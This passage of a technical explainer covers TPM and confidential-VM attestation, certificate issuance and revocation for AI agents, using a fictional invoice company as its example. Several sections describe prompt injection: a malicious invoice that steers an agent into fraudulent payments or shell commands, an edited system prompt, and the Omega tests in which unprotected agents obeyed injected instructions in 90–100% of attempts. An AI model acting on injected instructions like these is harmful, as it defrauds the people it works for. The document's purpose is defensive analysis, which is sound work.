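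The toy function is too weak for real use. With the register at 82, the altered bootloader could report a kernel measurement of 75, and 8275 leaves a remainder of 30, the same as an unaltered boot. A real TPM normally uses SHA-256, which has a 32-byte output and makes it computationally infeasible to find a measurement that returns the register to an expected value. Real machines also use separate registers for measurements of firmware, boot code and settings.

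Measured boot only records the components a machine starts. Secure Boot, a separate feature, refuses to start a component without an accepted signature. A machine with measured boot alone will start an altered bootloader, so someone has to read the registers to detect the change and then act on it.

### A quote

The company can't simply have the SPIRE agent read out the registers, because malware on the machine could replace the answer. It asks for a quote instead, which is a signed report of the register values:

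1. The server sends a nonce, a random value that it has never used before.
2. The SPIRE agent passes the nonce to the TPM and lists the registers that the server wants.
3. With the AK, the TPM signs a statement that contains the nonce and a digest of those registers.
4. The machine returns the quote together with its event log, a list of everything it measured during the boot.
5. The server verifies the signature and the nonce. Then it replays the log by starting from the initial values and extending them with each entry in turn, and checks that the result matches the quote.
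6. The server compares each entry with its reference values, the measurements it expects from approved software.

The nonce stops a machine from saving a quote from a clean boot and sending it again after an attack. The log needs no protection of its own because step 5 catches a false one. In the toy example, a machine with the altered bootloader has 33 in its register, so a log that lists the original bootloader gives 30 and fails step 5. An accurate log passes step 5 but fails step 6, because 46 is not on the list. openSUSE's *Remote Attestation with Keylime* describes the checks in the same order, because only a log that reproduces the quoted values can show which hashes went into the registers.

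The log lets an administrator see, for example, that only the kernel changed. If the server instead compared only the final register values with a stored copy, a single firmware update would produce an unfamiliar number with no indication of the cause.

Reference values need regular maintenance. Before the company updates the kernel on its 200 machines, it has to add the new kernel's hash to the list, or the updated machines will fail the check. After the update, it has to remove the old hash, because a machine running an outdated kernel with a known security hole will pass the check as long as that kernel's hash is on the list.

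Boot measurements also cover only the boot process. Linux can continue measuring with its Integrity Measurement Architecture, which hashes programs and other chosen files as the system opens them and extends another TPM register. Red Hat's *SPIFFE/SPIRE and Keylime* (2025) argues that even a kernel rootkit can't erase these traces. That is true of entries made before the rootkit took over. But malware that enters a running kernel through a memory flaw, without opening a new file, may leave no entry and can then stop the kernel from recording anything further.

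### Who checks the evidence

The IETF's Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) architecture, written by Birkholz and colleagues, defines standard names for the parties in an attestation exchange. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks the evidence and produces a result. The relying party uses that result to make a decision, such as whether to issue a certificate.

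At the invoice company, each of the 200 machines is an attester and the Agent Issuing CA is the relying party. The verifier can be part of the SPIRE server or a separate service. It relies on an endorser, here the TPM's manufacturer, which vouches for the chip, and on a reference value provider, which could be the Linux distributor or the company's own build system.

The architecture lets one program take several roles, but separating the verifier from the relying party helps because they apply different rules. For example, a verifier might report that a machine runs last month's kernel. The company could accept that result for an agent that reads mail and reject it for one that books invoices.

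Attestation commonly follows one of two models. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and passes it to a verifier. In the passport model, the attester gets a result from the verifier and presents it to relying parties. An internal CA combines the two by having the evidence checked once and issuing a certificate, which the attester then presents to the gateway like a passport. The gateway never receives a quote, so it can't determine from an ordinary certificate whether the CA checked a quote or a join token.

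### A certificate for a key inside the TPM

A good quote says nothing about the private key in a certificate request. The SPIRE agent might have generated that key in memory, where malware could copy it. To show that a key is in the TPM, the machine needs one more signed statement, a key attestation:

1. The TPM generates a new key pair, with attributes that forbid its export.
2. The CA sends a nonce.
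3. The TPM signs the new key's name and the nonce with the AK. As with the AK itself, the name is a hash of the public key and its attributes.
4. The machine sends this statement, the key's description and an ordinary certificate request signed with the new key.

The CA issues the certificate only if

- credential activation has linked the AK to a TPM that the company accepts;
- the AK's signature is valid and covers the CA's nonce;
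- the name in the statement is the hash of the description;
- the attributes show that the TPM generated the private key itself and will not export it;
- the public key in the description is the one in the certificate request.

Without the last condition, an attacker on the machine could generate one key in the TPM and another in memory, send a valid attestation for the first, and receive a certificate for the second.

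A private key described as "inside the TPM" is usually stored in a file on disk, because TPMs have little storage. The file is encrypted with a parent key that never leaves the chip. SPIRL's *TPM Device Identity*, documentation for a commercial SPIFFE product, describes how the TPM loads this file, decrypts it internally and signs with the key. A copy of the file is useless on another machine. Because the keys are kept on disk, the chip's limited storage doesn't prevent a machine from having a separate TPM key for each of its 50 invoice agents.

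### TPM checks in SPIRE

*SPIRE TPM Plugin* (2022), an open-source add-on from Bloomberg, identifies a machine by credential activation alone. The server accepts an EK if a listed manufacturer's CA signed its certificate, or if the EK's hash is on the server's own list. The machine then gets a SPIFFE ID that ends in a hash of the TPM's public key.

A list of manufacturers is easier to maintain, but it accepts any genuine TPM from those manufacturers, including one in a server that an attacker bought. The attacker's machine would get a SPIFFE ID, which does little harm as long as every registration entry names particular machines as its parent. A list of hashes prevents unlisted machines from getting an ID at all, but 200 machines require 200 hashes, ideally recorded when the machines arrive. It is also the only option for TPMs that have no EK certificate.

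The TPM check that comes with SPIRE uses a device identity, or DevID, which consists of a key in the TPM and a certificate that names the device. SPIFFE lists the check as a method for machines with a TPM and a DevID certificate already installed. Keylime's *IDevID and IAK* describes the initial DevID, which the manufacturer creates in the factory to last for the life of the product. The owner can later add a local DevID with a name of their choice, and can replace or revoke it.

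SPIRL's version of the check accepts only local DevIDs and combines three proofs:

- The TPM generates a new AK and uses it to certify that the DevID key is in the same chip.
- The machine signs a nonce with the DevID key.
- The machine completes credential activation, which links the AK to the EK.

An attacker who copies the DevID certificate to another machine fails the first proof, and one who copies the EK certificate fails the third. A software TPM emulator passes only if the operator has put its EK or the EK's issuer on the accepted list. SPIRE's built-in check works in much the same way. InfraCloud's *Device & Workload Authentication using TPM, SPIRE & Envoy* describes two challenges from the server, one of which requires the machine to prove that it holds the DevID key.

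Installing a certificate on each machine gives the company readable names such as `finance-042` and a list of machines that it controls. But the bootstrapping problem returns in another form, because the company needs a way to decide which TPMs receive a DevID. A sensible time to do this is before the machines leave the company's staging room.

Neither method reads the boot registers, so a machine with a modified kernel passes both if it still has the right TPM and keys. Red Hat's article presents an experimental SPIRE plugin that adds a check of these registers through Keylime, an open-source attestation system. The SPIRE server first checks with Keylime that the machine is registered and currently passes its policy. It then sends a nonce, receives a quote signed by the machine's AK, and has Keylime validate the quote before issuing the SPIRE agent's certificate.

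As of January 2025, users had to compile the plugin themselves, and a registration entry could not yet require a particular Keylime policy. A larger limitation is that the SPIRE agent goes through this exchange when the machine comes online and afterwards uses its stored identity to serve agents. Keylime continues to monitor the machine, but the plugin's exchange does not by itself withdraw a certificate already issued. Ryan Hurst makes the general point on Unmitigated Risk that boot-time attestation shows a system was valid when it started, but not whether it is still valid five hours later, when it does the work that matters.

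### Device attestation through ACME

A company that doesn't use SPIRE, or wants hardware keys for a few components, can request certificates through an extension to ACME. Weeks, Mallaya and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME) Device Attestation Extension*, replace the usual proof of control over a DNS name with an attestation. For the gateway's machine, the procedure would be:

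1. The machine orders a certificate for its permanent identifier, typically a serial number.
2. The CA sends a challenge with a random token.
3. The machine combines the token with a digest of its ACME account key. It returns an attestation statement that covers the result, the new public key and the device's identity.
4. The CA checks that a trusted authority vouches for the statement, that the token is right, and that the identifier matches the order.
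5. The machine sends a certificate request, and the CA checks that it contains the attested key.

Weeks and colleagues call the result a three-way binding between the attestation, the key in the request and the device in the order. The attestation statement uses the format of WebAuthn, the standard behind passkeys, so one CA can accept evidence from TPMs, Apple devices and security keys. With a TPM, the AK first needs its own certificate, which a separate attestation CA can issue after credential activation.

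The draft leaves the company to work out how to verify each kind of statement, and the kinds differ in strength. Some statements carry a TPM manufacturer's assurance that a key is in hardware, while others show only that an operating system protects the key. The draft also recommends that the CA accept requests only from accounts it has already linked to the organisation, because a stranger's laptop can produce a genuine attestation too.

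During a gradual rollout, the CA may offer the device challenge alongside older ones and require the applicant to complete only one. This helps a company whose older machines have no suitable TPM. But as long as an older challenge remains available for the gateway's name, an attacker can choose it, so a certificate from that CA is not evidence that the key is held in hardware.

Serial numbers also make poor names for software. Weeks and colleagues advise that workload certificates contain a logical name, such as a SPIFFE ID, and that the CA use the hardware attestation only to authorise the first certificate. With a serial number in its certificate, the gateway's identity would change whenever the company replaced its server, and anyone who saw the certificate could track the hardware.

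The draft is not yet a standard. In May 2026 the IETF invited final comments on publishing revision 03 as a Proposed Standard. The IETF's *Review request* (2026) lists revision 07 as under steering group evaluation in June. Revision 10 followed on 10 August and expires on 11 February 2027 unless a newer text replaces it. Seven revisions in about three months suggest that an early implementation may need changes. The developer Morten Linderud reports that step-ca, an open-source CA, already supports the new challenge and that TPM keys can be used with it.

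### Which method proves what

Product descriptions often use "TPM-attested" for any of these checks. The table separates them, assuming that the company has configured each method correctly.

| Method | Genuine, recognised TPM | Known software at boot | Key of the issued certificate is in the TPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SPIRE TPM Plugin* | Yes | No | No |
| SPIRE's DevID check | Yes | No | No, only the DevID key |
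| Keylime plugin for SPIRE | Yes | Yes, if the policy covers it | No |
| ACME extension with a TPM | Yes | Not from the key attestation | Yes |

A machine can satisfy any one column without satisfying the others. A machine with a genuine TPM may have booted malware. A machine that booted approved software may still hold the invoice agent's key in ordinary memory. And a key that can't leave the TPM may be on a machine whose kernel an attacker has replaced. The attacker can then use the key without copying it.

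An auditor who reads that the company's agents have "hardware-backed identities" should therefore ask which of the three statements the CA checked before it issued the agents' own certificates. All three statements also depend on the TPM, so a hardware flaw or a virtual TPM changes whom the company has to trust.

### Why agents' keys often stay in memory

Many systems attest the machine with a TPM and then give the agents short-lived keys that are kept outside the TPM. SPIRE works this way with any of the plugins above, because the SPIFFE interface returns the private key unencrypted. Because the keys are short-lived, this weakens security less than one might expect.

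Suppose an intruder gets into a machine that runs an invoice agent at 09:20, and the company shuts the intruder out at 09:30. The intruder can use the agent's key during those ten minutes wherever it is stored. If the key is in memory, the intruder can also copy it and pose as the agent from another computer for a further 30 minutes, until the certificate expires at 10:00. Keeping the key in the TPM prevents the copying, so the misuse ends at 09:30.

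The hardware shortens an intruder's access by at most the remaining life of the certificate. That is under an hour for one-hour certificates but could be most of a year for one-year certificates. This assumes that the company actually shuts the intruder out.

If the agents' keys were kept in the TPM, fifty agents on a machine would share one TPM, which signs much more slowly than the main processor. Each agent's container would also need access to the TPM device, so a shell command planted through a malicious invoice could reach it too. Short-lived keys in memory also make it easy to restart an agent on another machine, where it receives a new certificate.

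Hurst, who worked at Google, recalls on Unmitigated Risk that the company adopted a similar arrangement for employees' Macs because Apple would not provide attestations for arbitrary keys in its secure processor. Google used TPM-backed credentials on Windows and Linux machines. For Macs, Apple eventually offered a credential that identified the enrolling device, and Google used it to issue a short-lived credential, which the operating system stored and used for daily authentication.

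The gateway is a better candidate for a key in the TPM. Its name gives direct access to the ledger. It also runs on a single machine and doesn't start and stop all day, so tying its key to one chip causes little inconvenience. If the company gives the gateway a certificate that lasts for weeks, the saving in the example above grows accordingly.

### Linking attestation to an agent's actions

Everything so far happens before the agent does any work. An auditor who later examines the €4,200 booking has a log entry from the agent's own software, which may have been altered. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, proposes tying such a record to a quote. The record, an "action evidence package", is signed and contains what the agent did, who authorised it and the outcome. Sokolov hashes the outcome and combines the digest with the verifier's nonce. The TPM then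 includes the combined value in its signed quote, in the field that normally holds the nonce alone.

Sokolov tested this without a real TPM. The experiment used swtpm, a software emulator, on one workstation, with a simulated boot that extended four registers. The fourth register held a made-up digest that stood in for the language model. The action record was synthetic too, and a small program played the verifier by checking the signature, the nonce and the register values. The four tests came out as designed:

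| Test | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Expected registers and a fresh nonce | Attested |
| A different digest in the model's register | Contested |
| The first quote, replayed against a new nonce | Expired |
| The first quote, with a forged outcome | Rejected |

The results show that the protocol can run on existing TPM commands. As Sokolov acknowledges, they provide no evidence about resistance to attack on real hardware. They were also largely predictable, because changing the data a quote covers invalidates its signature. Sokolov pairs each platform verdict with an authorisation verdict, but the test was set up so that every record was authorised, so it covered only three of the nine possible pairs.

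The rejected forgery is the most useful of the four cases because it means that nobody can attach a different outcome to a valid quote later. But the TPM can't check whether the original outcome was true. Software on the machine supplies that part of the quote, so a program can record a false booking and have the TPM sign its digest. The auditor has to infer from the register values that the program recorded the outcome accurately, which requires measuring the agent's software as well as the kernel. Even then, a malicious invoice can mislead an unmodified agent into making a fraudulent payment that is both authorised and attested.

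Measuring the model is harder than the experiment suggests. A machine that runs the model locally could extend a register with the hash of the model file. But the invoice agents call their model over a network, so the company's TPMs have no access to the file, and the model provider would have to supply evidence from its own machines.

Even with such evidence, an auditor usually could not repeat the calculation. Language models often choose words partly at random, and the binding, as Sokolov notes, only ties a particular outcome to a particular machine state. To reproduce the output, the auditor would also need the sampling settings, the state of the random number generator, and numerical software that gives identical results on every run.

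## Limits of TPM attestation and the use of confidential virtual machines

Boot measurements cover only startup, so a machine that an intruder takes over later still passes attestation with a new quote. Requesting quotes more often helps only if the machine also measures what it loads after booting.

### Compromise after boot

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture supplies such measurements, and a verifier such as Keylime can request them at intervals and look for hashes that the company hasn't approved. If an intruder installs a remote-control program on one of the invoice company's 200 machines, its hash appears in the next quote.

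Agents are awkward to measure because many of them are Python scripts. The kernel runs the Python interpreter and may treat the agent's own code as ordinary data. The company then has to extend the measurement policy to those files and approve new hashes with every release. Code that the interpreter receives over the network or on the command line is not in a file, so it leaves no entry in the measurement log. An agent with a shell tool may run such commands frequently.

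Repeated attestation also leaves gaps between checks. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) cites a measurement of about 550 milliseconds for one TPM quote, which is acceptable once a minute but too slow before every tool call. An intruder who needs ten seconds to copy an agent's key can finish before the next quote. A failed check then limits the damage only if the CA responds by no longer renewing the machine's certificates.

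### Reference values after an update

The company can reduce the work of keeping its reference values current in two ways.

One option is for the build system to sign a list of hashes for each release, and the verifier accepts the list automatically. Whoever controls the build system then decides what counts as healthy. This option suits the invoice company, whose machines all run the same image.

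A verifier can instead check who signed the software rather than which version it is. One TPM register records the Secure Boot settings and the keys that approved the boot components, and its value usually stays the same after a kernel update. But a verifier that checks only this register will accept any kernel that the distributor has signed and Secure Boot hasn't since blocked, including an old one with a known vulnerability.

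### Relayed quotes

A nonce proves that a quote is new, but not that it came from the machine at the other end of the connection. Suppose an attacker has planted malware on `finance-042`, which booted normally, and wants a certificate for a laptop. The laptop contacts the CA, claiming to be `finance-042`, and forwards the CA's nonce to the malware. The malware has the TPM on `finance-042` sign a quote and returns it to the laptop, which sends it to the CA. The signature, nonce and register values are all correct, so a CA that checks nothing else will certify a key on the laptop.

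The best defence is the key attestation from the previous section, because the CA then certifies only a key inside the same TPM. The laptop could still use that key by forwarding every handshake to `finance-042`, but it would lose access as soon as the company cleaned or disconnected that machine.

If agents' keys stay in memory, the machine can instead combine the nonce with a digest of its own public key before requesting the quote. This stops an attacker who only forwards messages, because uncompromised software on `finance-042` never inserts the laptop's key. However, malware that can send commands to the TPM can insert any key.

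### Prompts, memory and tools

An agent's behaviour also depends on its system prompt, notes it saved from earlier tasks, and the tool descriptions it downloads from tool servers. A machine normally measures none of these, so someone could edit the invoice agent's prompt to make it approve every supplier without changing the boot registers.

The company can put the prompt and the approved tool descriptions inside the container image. The image digest in the SPIRE registration entry then covers them, so changing the prompt requires a new release. The digest of a tool description shows only that the company reviewed that text, and the tool server can still run different code behind the same description.

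An agent's saved memory has no correct hash to compare against, because it is supposed to change. An append-only log can show which agent wrote each note and whether the note was later altered. But if the agent copied a note from a malicious invoice, the entry will still pass both checks.

### Flaws in TPMs

All these defences assume that the TPM itself works. Researchers have broken that assumption several times:

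| Flaw | Affected | What an attacker could gain | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA (2017) | RSA keys generated by Infineon chips, including many TPMs | The private key, calculated from the public key | New firmware, then replacement of the weak keys |
| TPM-FAIL (2019) | Intel's firmware TPM and an STMicroelectronics chip | Elliptic-curve private keys, from differences in signing time | Firmware updates |
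| faulTPM (2023) | Firmware TPMs on some AMD processors | The TPM's stored secrets, after hours of physical access | No complete fix for existing processors |
| State rollback (2026) | Firmware TPMs on many AMD systems, and on others with Winbond flash chips | Many more guesses at a PIN, with physical access | No fix for the causes as of November 2026 |

ROCA and TPM-FAIL are the most relevant to certificates because neither required physical access. TPM-FAIL reports recovering a key from a VPN server over a network in about five hours. A gateway that signs TLS handshakes with a TPM key is a similar target. The STMicroelectronics chip had passed an independent security certification that did not catch the timing leak.

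The 2026 flaw arises from how firmware TPMs store data. A firmware TPM runs inside the processor and keeps its encrypted state on a separate flash chip. An attacker can't read or alter that state, but an old copy is still validly encrypted, so the system needs a counter to recognise it as old. In *Hello Again*, Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) found that Winbond flash chips could leak the key that protects this counter, and that AMD's controller did not check that the counter had advanced. Two AMD desktops without such counters accepted old state.

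Restoring old state resets the TPM's count of wrong PINs. At the speed the team measured, an attacker could try every four-digit Windows login PIN in 40 hours, compared with 69 days under the normal limits. For a six-digit PIN on an encrypted disk, the time fell from 19 years to 20 days. Werling and colleagues report that Winbond was considering a hardware revision and AMD had not committed to a fix. Microsoft agreed to raise its recommended minimum login PIN to six digits.

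The attack should have little direct effect on the invoice company, because it did not extract attestation keys and servers that start unattended have no PIN to guess. Separate TPM chips avoid this storage problem, but their connections to the processor are exposed. Someone who opens the machine may be able to read data from those connections or reset the chip.

The company should record each TPM's model and firmware version beside its endorsement key. When another flaw is found, the company can identify the affected machines and reject their attestation evidence until it has updated them. It must also replace any keys the flaw has exposed.

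### Virtual TPMs in rented machines

A machine rented from a cloud provider usually has a virtual TPM, a program that accepts the same commands as a physical TPM. No chip manufacturer certifies its keys, so the company has to rely on the provider's certificates or records.

A virtual TPM helps against an intruder inside the rented machine, who can't export the TPM's keys or rewrite its boot registers. In an ordinary virtual machine, it doesn't protect against the provider, because an administrator who controls the host could copy the TPM's keys or make it sign false measurements. That administrator could also read the agents' memory directly, so a company that already accepts that risk adds little risk by trusting the provider's attestation.

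### Confidential virtual machines

A confidential virtual machine is meant to protect its contents from the provider as well. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's software can't read, and signs a report on the virtual machine's starting state. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP, and Intel's is called TDX.

The company can use this report to decide whether to release a secret. With AMD's version, attestation-gated key release could work as follows:

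1. The host loads the virtual machine, and a small security processor on the same chip hashes its initial contents.
2. The virtual machine starts, generates a key pair in encrypted memory and receives a nonce from a key broker, the service that holds the secret.
3. It requests a report that includes a digest of the nonce and its public key.
4. The security processor signs this digest together with the measurement of the initial contents, the configuration and the firmware version.
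5. The broker checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the measurement with its reference value.
6. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the secret with the virtual machine's public key and sends it.

The invoice company could release its mail provider's password this way. For an agent's own identity, the CA can skip step 6 and issue a certificate for the key pair from step 2, so nobody has to send a private key.

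AMD ties the signing key to the firmware version, so that someone who breaks old firmware cannot pass it off as new. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe the derivation. In simplified form, the chip contains a root seed *s*, and firmware version *v* receives

k_v = H^(255 − v)(s)

where the exponent is the number of times the chip applies the hash function H. Version 8 therefore receives a value that hashes to version 7's value. An attacker with k₇ would have to reverse the hash to get k₈. The scheme depends entirely on keeping *s* secret.

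#### Software that starts later

The processor's report covers only what the host loaded at launch. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, from Confidential AI, a company that sells such systems, explains that if a whole Kubernetes machine is confidential, two containers on it share the same report, because they start after launch. A broker that relied on the report alone could give the ledger agent's secret to the mail agent.

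The company's system adds a separate identity for each workload and treats Kubernetes' control software as hostile. A container gets a key only if both its image and its arguments match the expected ones. At the invoice company, this would stop a cluster administrator from evading SPIRE's image check by starting the genuine image with a different command.

#### What the large providers attest

The providers differ in what their evidence covers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses this technology, compares three of them:

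- On Microsoft's Azure, the processor measures a layer of Microsoft software, which then runs a virtual TPM that records the customer's boot. The virtual TPM's certificate shows that the machine is in Azure. Microsoft has published the layer's source code, but customers can't confirm that the running copy matches it.
- On Google Cloud, customers can check the processor's report directly. Google publishes its firmware in binary form and signs the measurements, but does not publish the source. Nothing in the report shows that the machine is in a Google data centre.
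- Amazon's Nitro system has a simpler report that Amazon signs itself. It does not protect against an Amazon insider with physical access.

The post concludes that customers of all three still have to trust the operator. One reason is that the host can give a confidential machine hardware descriptions containing code that the guest's kernel executes. If the launch measurement omits those descriptions, the machine can run the host's code and still have a correct attestation report.

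### Omega: many agents in one confidential machine

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine. Giving each agent its own machine would be slow, because one took about 18 seconds to start in the paper's tests. It would also limit the number of agents per server, because AMD's hardware supports only about 500 of these machines on each.

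Omega's design uses three of the privilege levels that AMD processors provide within a confidential machine:

- A small trusted monitor has the highest level. It runs a virtual TPM and controls which memory the other parts can access.
- The agent platform has the middle level. It starts agents, checks their calls against a policy and keeps a tamper-evident log.
- The agents and the language model have the lowest level. Agents cannot reach the network except through the platform.

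The model runs on an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode. The GPU has its own attestation and an encrypted link to the virtual machine. Omega also measures the agents' code, the model and any custom additions to the model. The user checks the platform once, and later reports combine the platform's stored measurements with new measurements of the user's input, the policy and the result. Omega covers much of what TPM attestation leaves out, but only because the model runs inside the system.

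Bodea and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the host's operating system, storage and network. They exclude physical attacks, side channels (leaks through effects such as timing) and denial of service. They also assume that a component continues to behave as measured once Omega has accepted it, so their threat model does not cover a later compromise of that component.

| Measurement | Result |
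|---|---|
| Time per agent turn, against one confidential machine per agent | 5–20% less |
| Time per turn, against ordinary virtual machines | 7% more on average |
| Time per turn, against containers | 36% more on average |
| Attesting the platform, the model and an agent | 8.3, 15.6 and 1.6 seconds |
| Attesting one input and output | About 0.2 seconds |
| Checking one tool call against the policy | About 0.04 seconds |

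The times per turn exclude the time spent calculating measurements. Omega can cache most of the slower attestation results, so the main delay for a long-running agent would be the 0.2 seconds per request.

The prototype that produced these figures lacked isolation between privilege levels, the main barrier between the agents and the platform, and the team switched off trusted boot for the tests. They estimated from the time taken to switch levels that the missing isolation would add at most 0.03% to the total time. That estimate may well be right, but the tests provide no evidence that the barrier would hold. The team also used an automated tool to prove the attestation protocol correct, assuming that the hardware's own attestation works.

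In tests of five kinds of prompt injection, agents without a policy carried out the attacker's instruction in 90–100% of attempts, and Omega's policies reduced this to zero. However, the researchers had written a policy to match each attack, and they counted one of the five as blocked because the system asked the user for confirmation. With the largest of the three models tested, the policy restored only part of the accuracy that agents lost under attack. They made the correct tool call 99% of the time without an attack, 71% under attack without a policy, and 81% under attack with one.

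### Physical attacks in 2025

Three attacks published in September and October 2025 made Omega's exclusion of physical attacks a serious limitation. In each, the attacker inserts a device between a server's memory module and its motherboard. Sakurai traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to a weakness in how the servers' processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, so an attacker who watches the memory traffic can recognise repeated values and eventually work out secrets.

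| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Contents of protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | The attestation key for Intel's SGX, which protects single programs |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including some attestation keys |

The cost figure for Battering RAM comes from researchers at KU Leuven, who developed the attack with colleagues in Birmingham and described the access they needed as "limited physical access to a server's motherboard". Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system kernel. Confidential computing is meant to stop an attacker who already has that control.

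According to the post on permissionless TEEs, the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes, and the researchers behind it forged an Intel report with nonsensical measurements that passed at the highest trust level. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying they could also use stolen keys to defeat NVIDIA's attestation and run AI workloads with no protection. A design like Omega's relies on both Intel and NVIDIA attestation reports.

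Guards at the data centre aren't enough to protect against stolen attestation keys, because an attacker can buy a server and extract its key at home. The attacker can then sign a false report that the server runs the invoice company's approved software. The company's broker would send its secrets to that server unless it also checks whose server signed the report.

#### The vendors' replies

Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix TEE.fail on existing chips. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not providing a mitigation. In its reply to the two earlier attacks, however, Intel (2025) pointed to an integrity mode on newer Xeon processors that gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It also advised anyone relying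 on attestation to understand how well the owner physically protects the server.

The vendors' position is consistent with their promises, but many customers buy confidential virtual machines so that they don't have to trust the people who run the data centre. AMD has sometimes gone further than its threat model requires. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for a different flaw that also required physical access to exploit.

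#### Checking who owns the server

Sakurai's TEE Anchor lets a verifier check whose server produced a report. The organisation that runs the servers reads each processor's unique identifier and issues an ordinary X.509 certificate for it. A verifier checks the processor's report as usual, then confirms that the identifier in the organisation's certificate matches the one in the processor's evidence. A report from an attacker's own server fails, even if the attacker used a stolen key to forge the measurement, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to a different processor.

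The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests on Intel machines. An internal CA could issue these certificates for servers the company owns, but the provider would have to vouch for rented servers. Intel has a similar scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsements, and AMD lets registered cloud providers use a signing key that identifies the provider. None of these schemes stops an insider who can reach the company's own servers.

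### A software attack on AMD's attestation

In May 2026, Shen and Qin extracted the root seed *s* from AMD's EPYC Milan, the first processor generation with SEV-SNP, using software alone and without physical access to the server. With the seed, an attacker can derive the signing key for any firmware version and forge a report that shows a fully updated machine. Their attacker has full control of the host and can replace its firmware, as a malicious cloud administrator could.

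The attack starts by running unauthorised code on old firmware. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* classifies this step as a legacy attack that updates prevented in 2021. When Shen and Qin reported that the step could also be used to obtain the root seed, AMD replied that no further action seemed necessary because the attack depends on the earlier flaw.

That reply is little help to a customer who rents the machine. The administrator can reinstall the old firmware. The customer would normally detect this from the version in the report, but can't trust that version once the seed has been stolen. Checking who owns the server doesn't help either, because the stolen seed belongs to one of the provider's genuine servers. The safest response is for the broker to refuse reports from Milan processors and require a newer generation.

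Newer processors also need updates. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a flaw in some recent Zen 5 products that could let a host administrator undermine the integrity of a confidential virtual machine. AMD has released or scheduled fixes.

### Choosing a protection

The invoice company could use TPM attestation for machines in its own building, where it already controls physical access. Confidential machines make more sense for rented servers, if the company wants protection from the provider's administrators and can obtain evidence of who owns the hardware. They can also contain a virtual TPM, so the company doesn't have to choose only one row of this table:

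| Protection | Attacker it stops | Attacker it does not stop | Whom the company must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key in software | Someone who can only observe or alter network traffic | Anyone who can read the machine's memory, disk or backups | The machine's administrators, and the provider if it is rented |
| Key held in a TPM | An intruder who wants to copy the key to another computer | An intruder who uses the key on that machine | The same parties, and the TPM's manufacturer |
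| TPM-attested node | Someone who altered the firmware, bootloader or kernel before startup | An intruder who arrives after boot and loads no measured file | The TPM's manufacturer, the firmware that measures first, and the supplier of reference values; for a virtual TPM, the provider |
| Confidential virtual machine | A host administrator who tries to read its memory or change its starting software | Someone with physical access to the server's memory, or an intruder who exploits a flaw in the software inside | The processor's manufacturer, whoever guards the server, and the authors of the measured software |

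## Renewal, expiry and revocation

The invoice agent's certificate is valid from 09:00 to 10:00, then expires automatically. To end trust in the agent sooner, the company has to revoke the certificate and make sure that every component that would accept it receives notice of the revocation.

### Revocation lists and status checks

A certificate revocation list (CRL) is a signed list of certificates that the CA has withdrawn before their expiry. The gateway downloads the list, checks the signature and looks up the serial number of each caller's certificate. The gateway will still accept a revoked certificate until it downloads an updated list, and *Shaping a Quantum-Resistant Future* (2026) notes that an update can take days.

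With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the gateway queries a server about one certificate and receives a signed response of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The response is usually fresher than a revocation list, but on the public web it typically stays valid for a few days. According to ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a blog post by a Chrome developer, an attacker can save a "good" response issued before the revocation and present it with the revoked certificate.

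Let's Encrypt has relied only on certificate revocation lists since August 2025, when it shut down an OCSP service that had handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, because each request shows the CA which website someone is visiting. This privacy risk matters little to the invoice company, which owns both ends of the connection. The other reason, the effort of running the service, applies to any CA.

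### When the status service is unreachable

A verifier that gets no answer can refuse the certificate, which is called hard-fail, or accept it, which is called soft-fail.

Hard-fail makes the status server a single point of failure. When Google's OCSP server went down in January 2018, a user who had configured a browser to hard-fail could not open any Google website. *Google's Certificate Revocation Server Is Down* (agwa.name, 2018) explains that most people did not notice, because Chrome did not make OCSP checks and other major browsers used soft-fail.

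ImperialViolet's post calls soft-fail "completely useless" for browsers, because an attacker must be able to intercept the victim's traffic to impersonate a website, and can usually block the status request too. This argument is weaker at the invoice company, where a thief with an agent's key connects to the gateway as a client and doesn't need to intercept anything. To get past a soft-fail check, the thief must also cut the gateway off from the status server. An intruder already on the company network might manage this by flooding the server with requests.

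With only one gateway, the company can avoid the choice by sending revocations to it directly. If the connection to the CA fails, the gateway still has the last list of revocations it received. *Atlas* (2026), a design for connected devices, has gateways download a compressed list of revoked certificates and check it locally during the handshake. *How to design a Public Key Infrastructure* (2024), written for a central bank's digital currency, suggests that a system with few certificates could inform the verifying parties by hand.

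### Relying on expiry

Many systems that use short-lived certificates do not publish revocation information for them. The internet standard *NoRevAvail for Public Key Certificates* (Housley, 2024) calls revoking such a certificate "unnecessary and pointless" when it is used for authentication, because it would expire before anyone could detect the theft of its key, report it and distribute revocation information. The standard defines a field that a CA can use to mark these certificates so that verifiers skip the revocation check.

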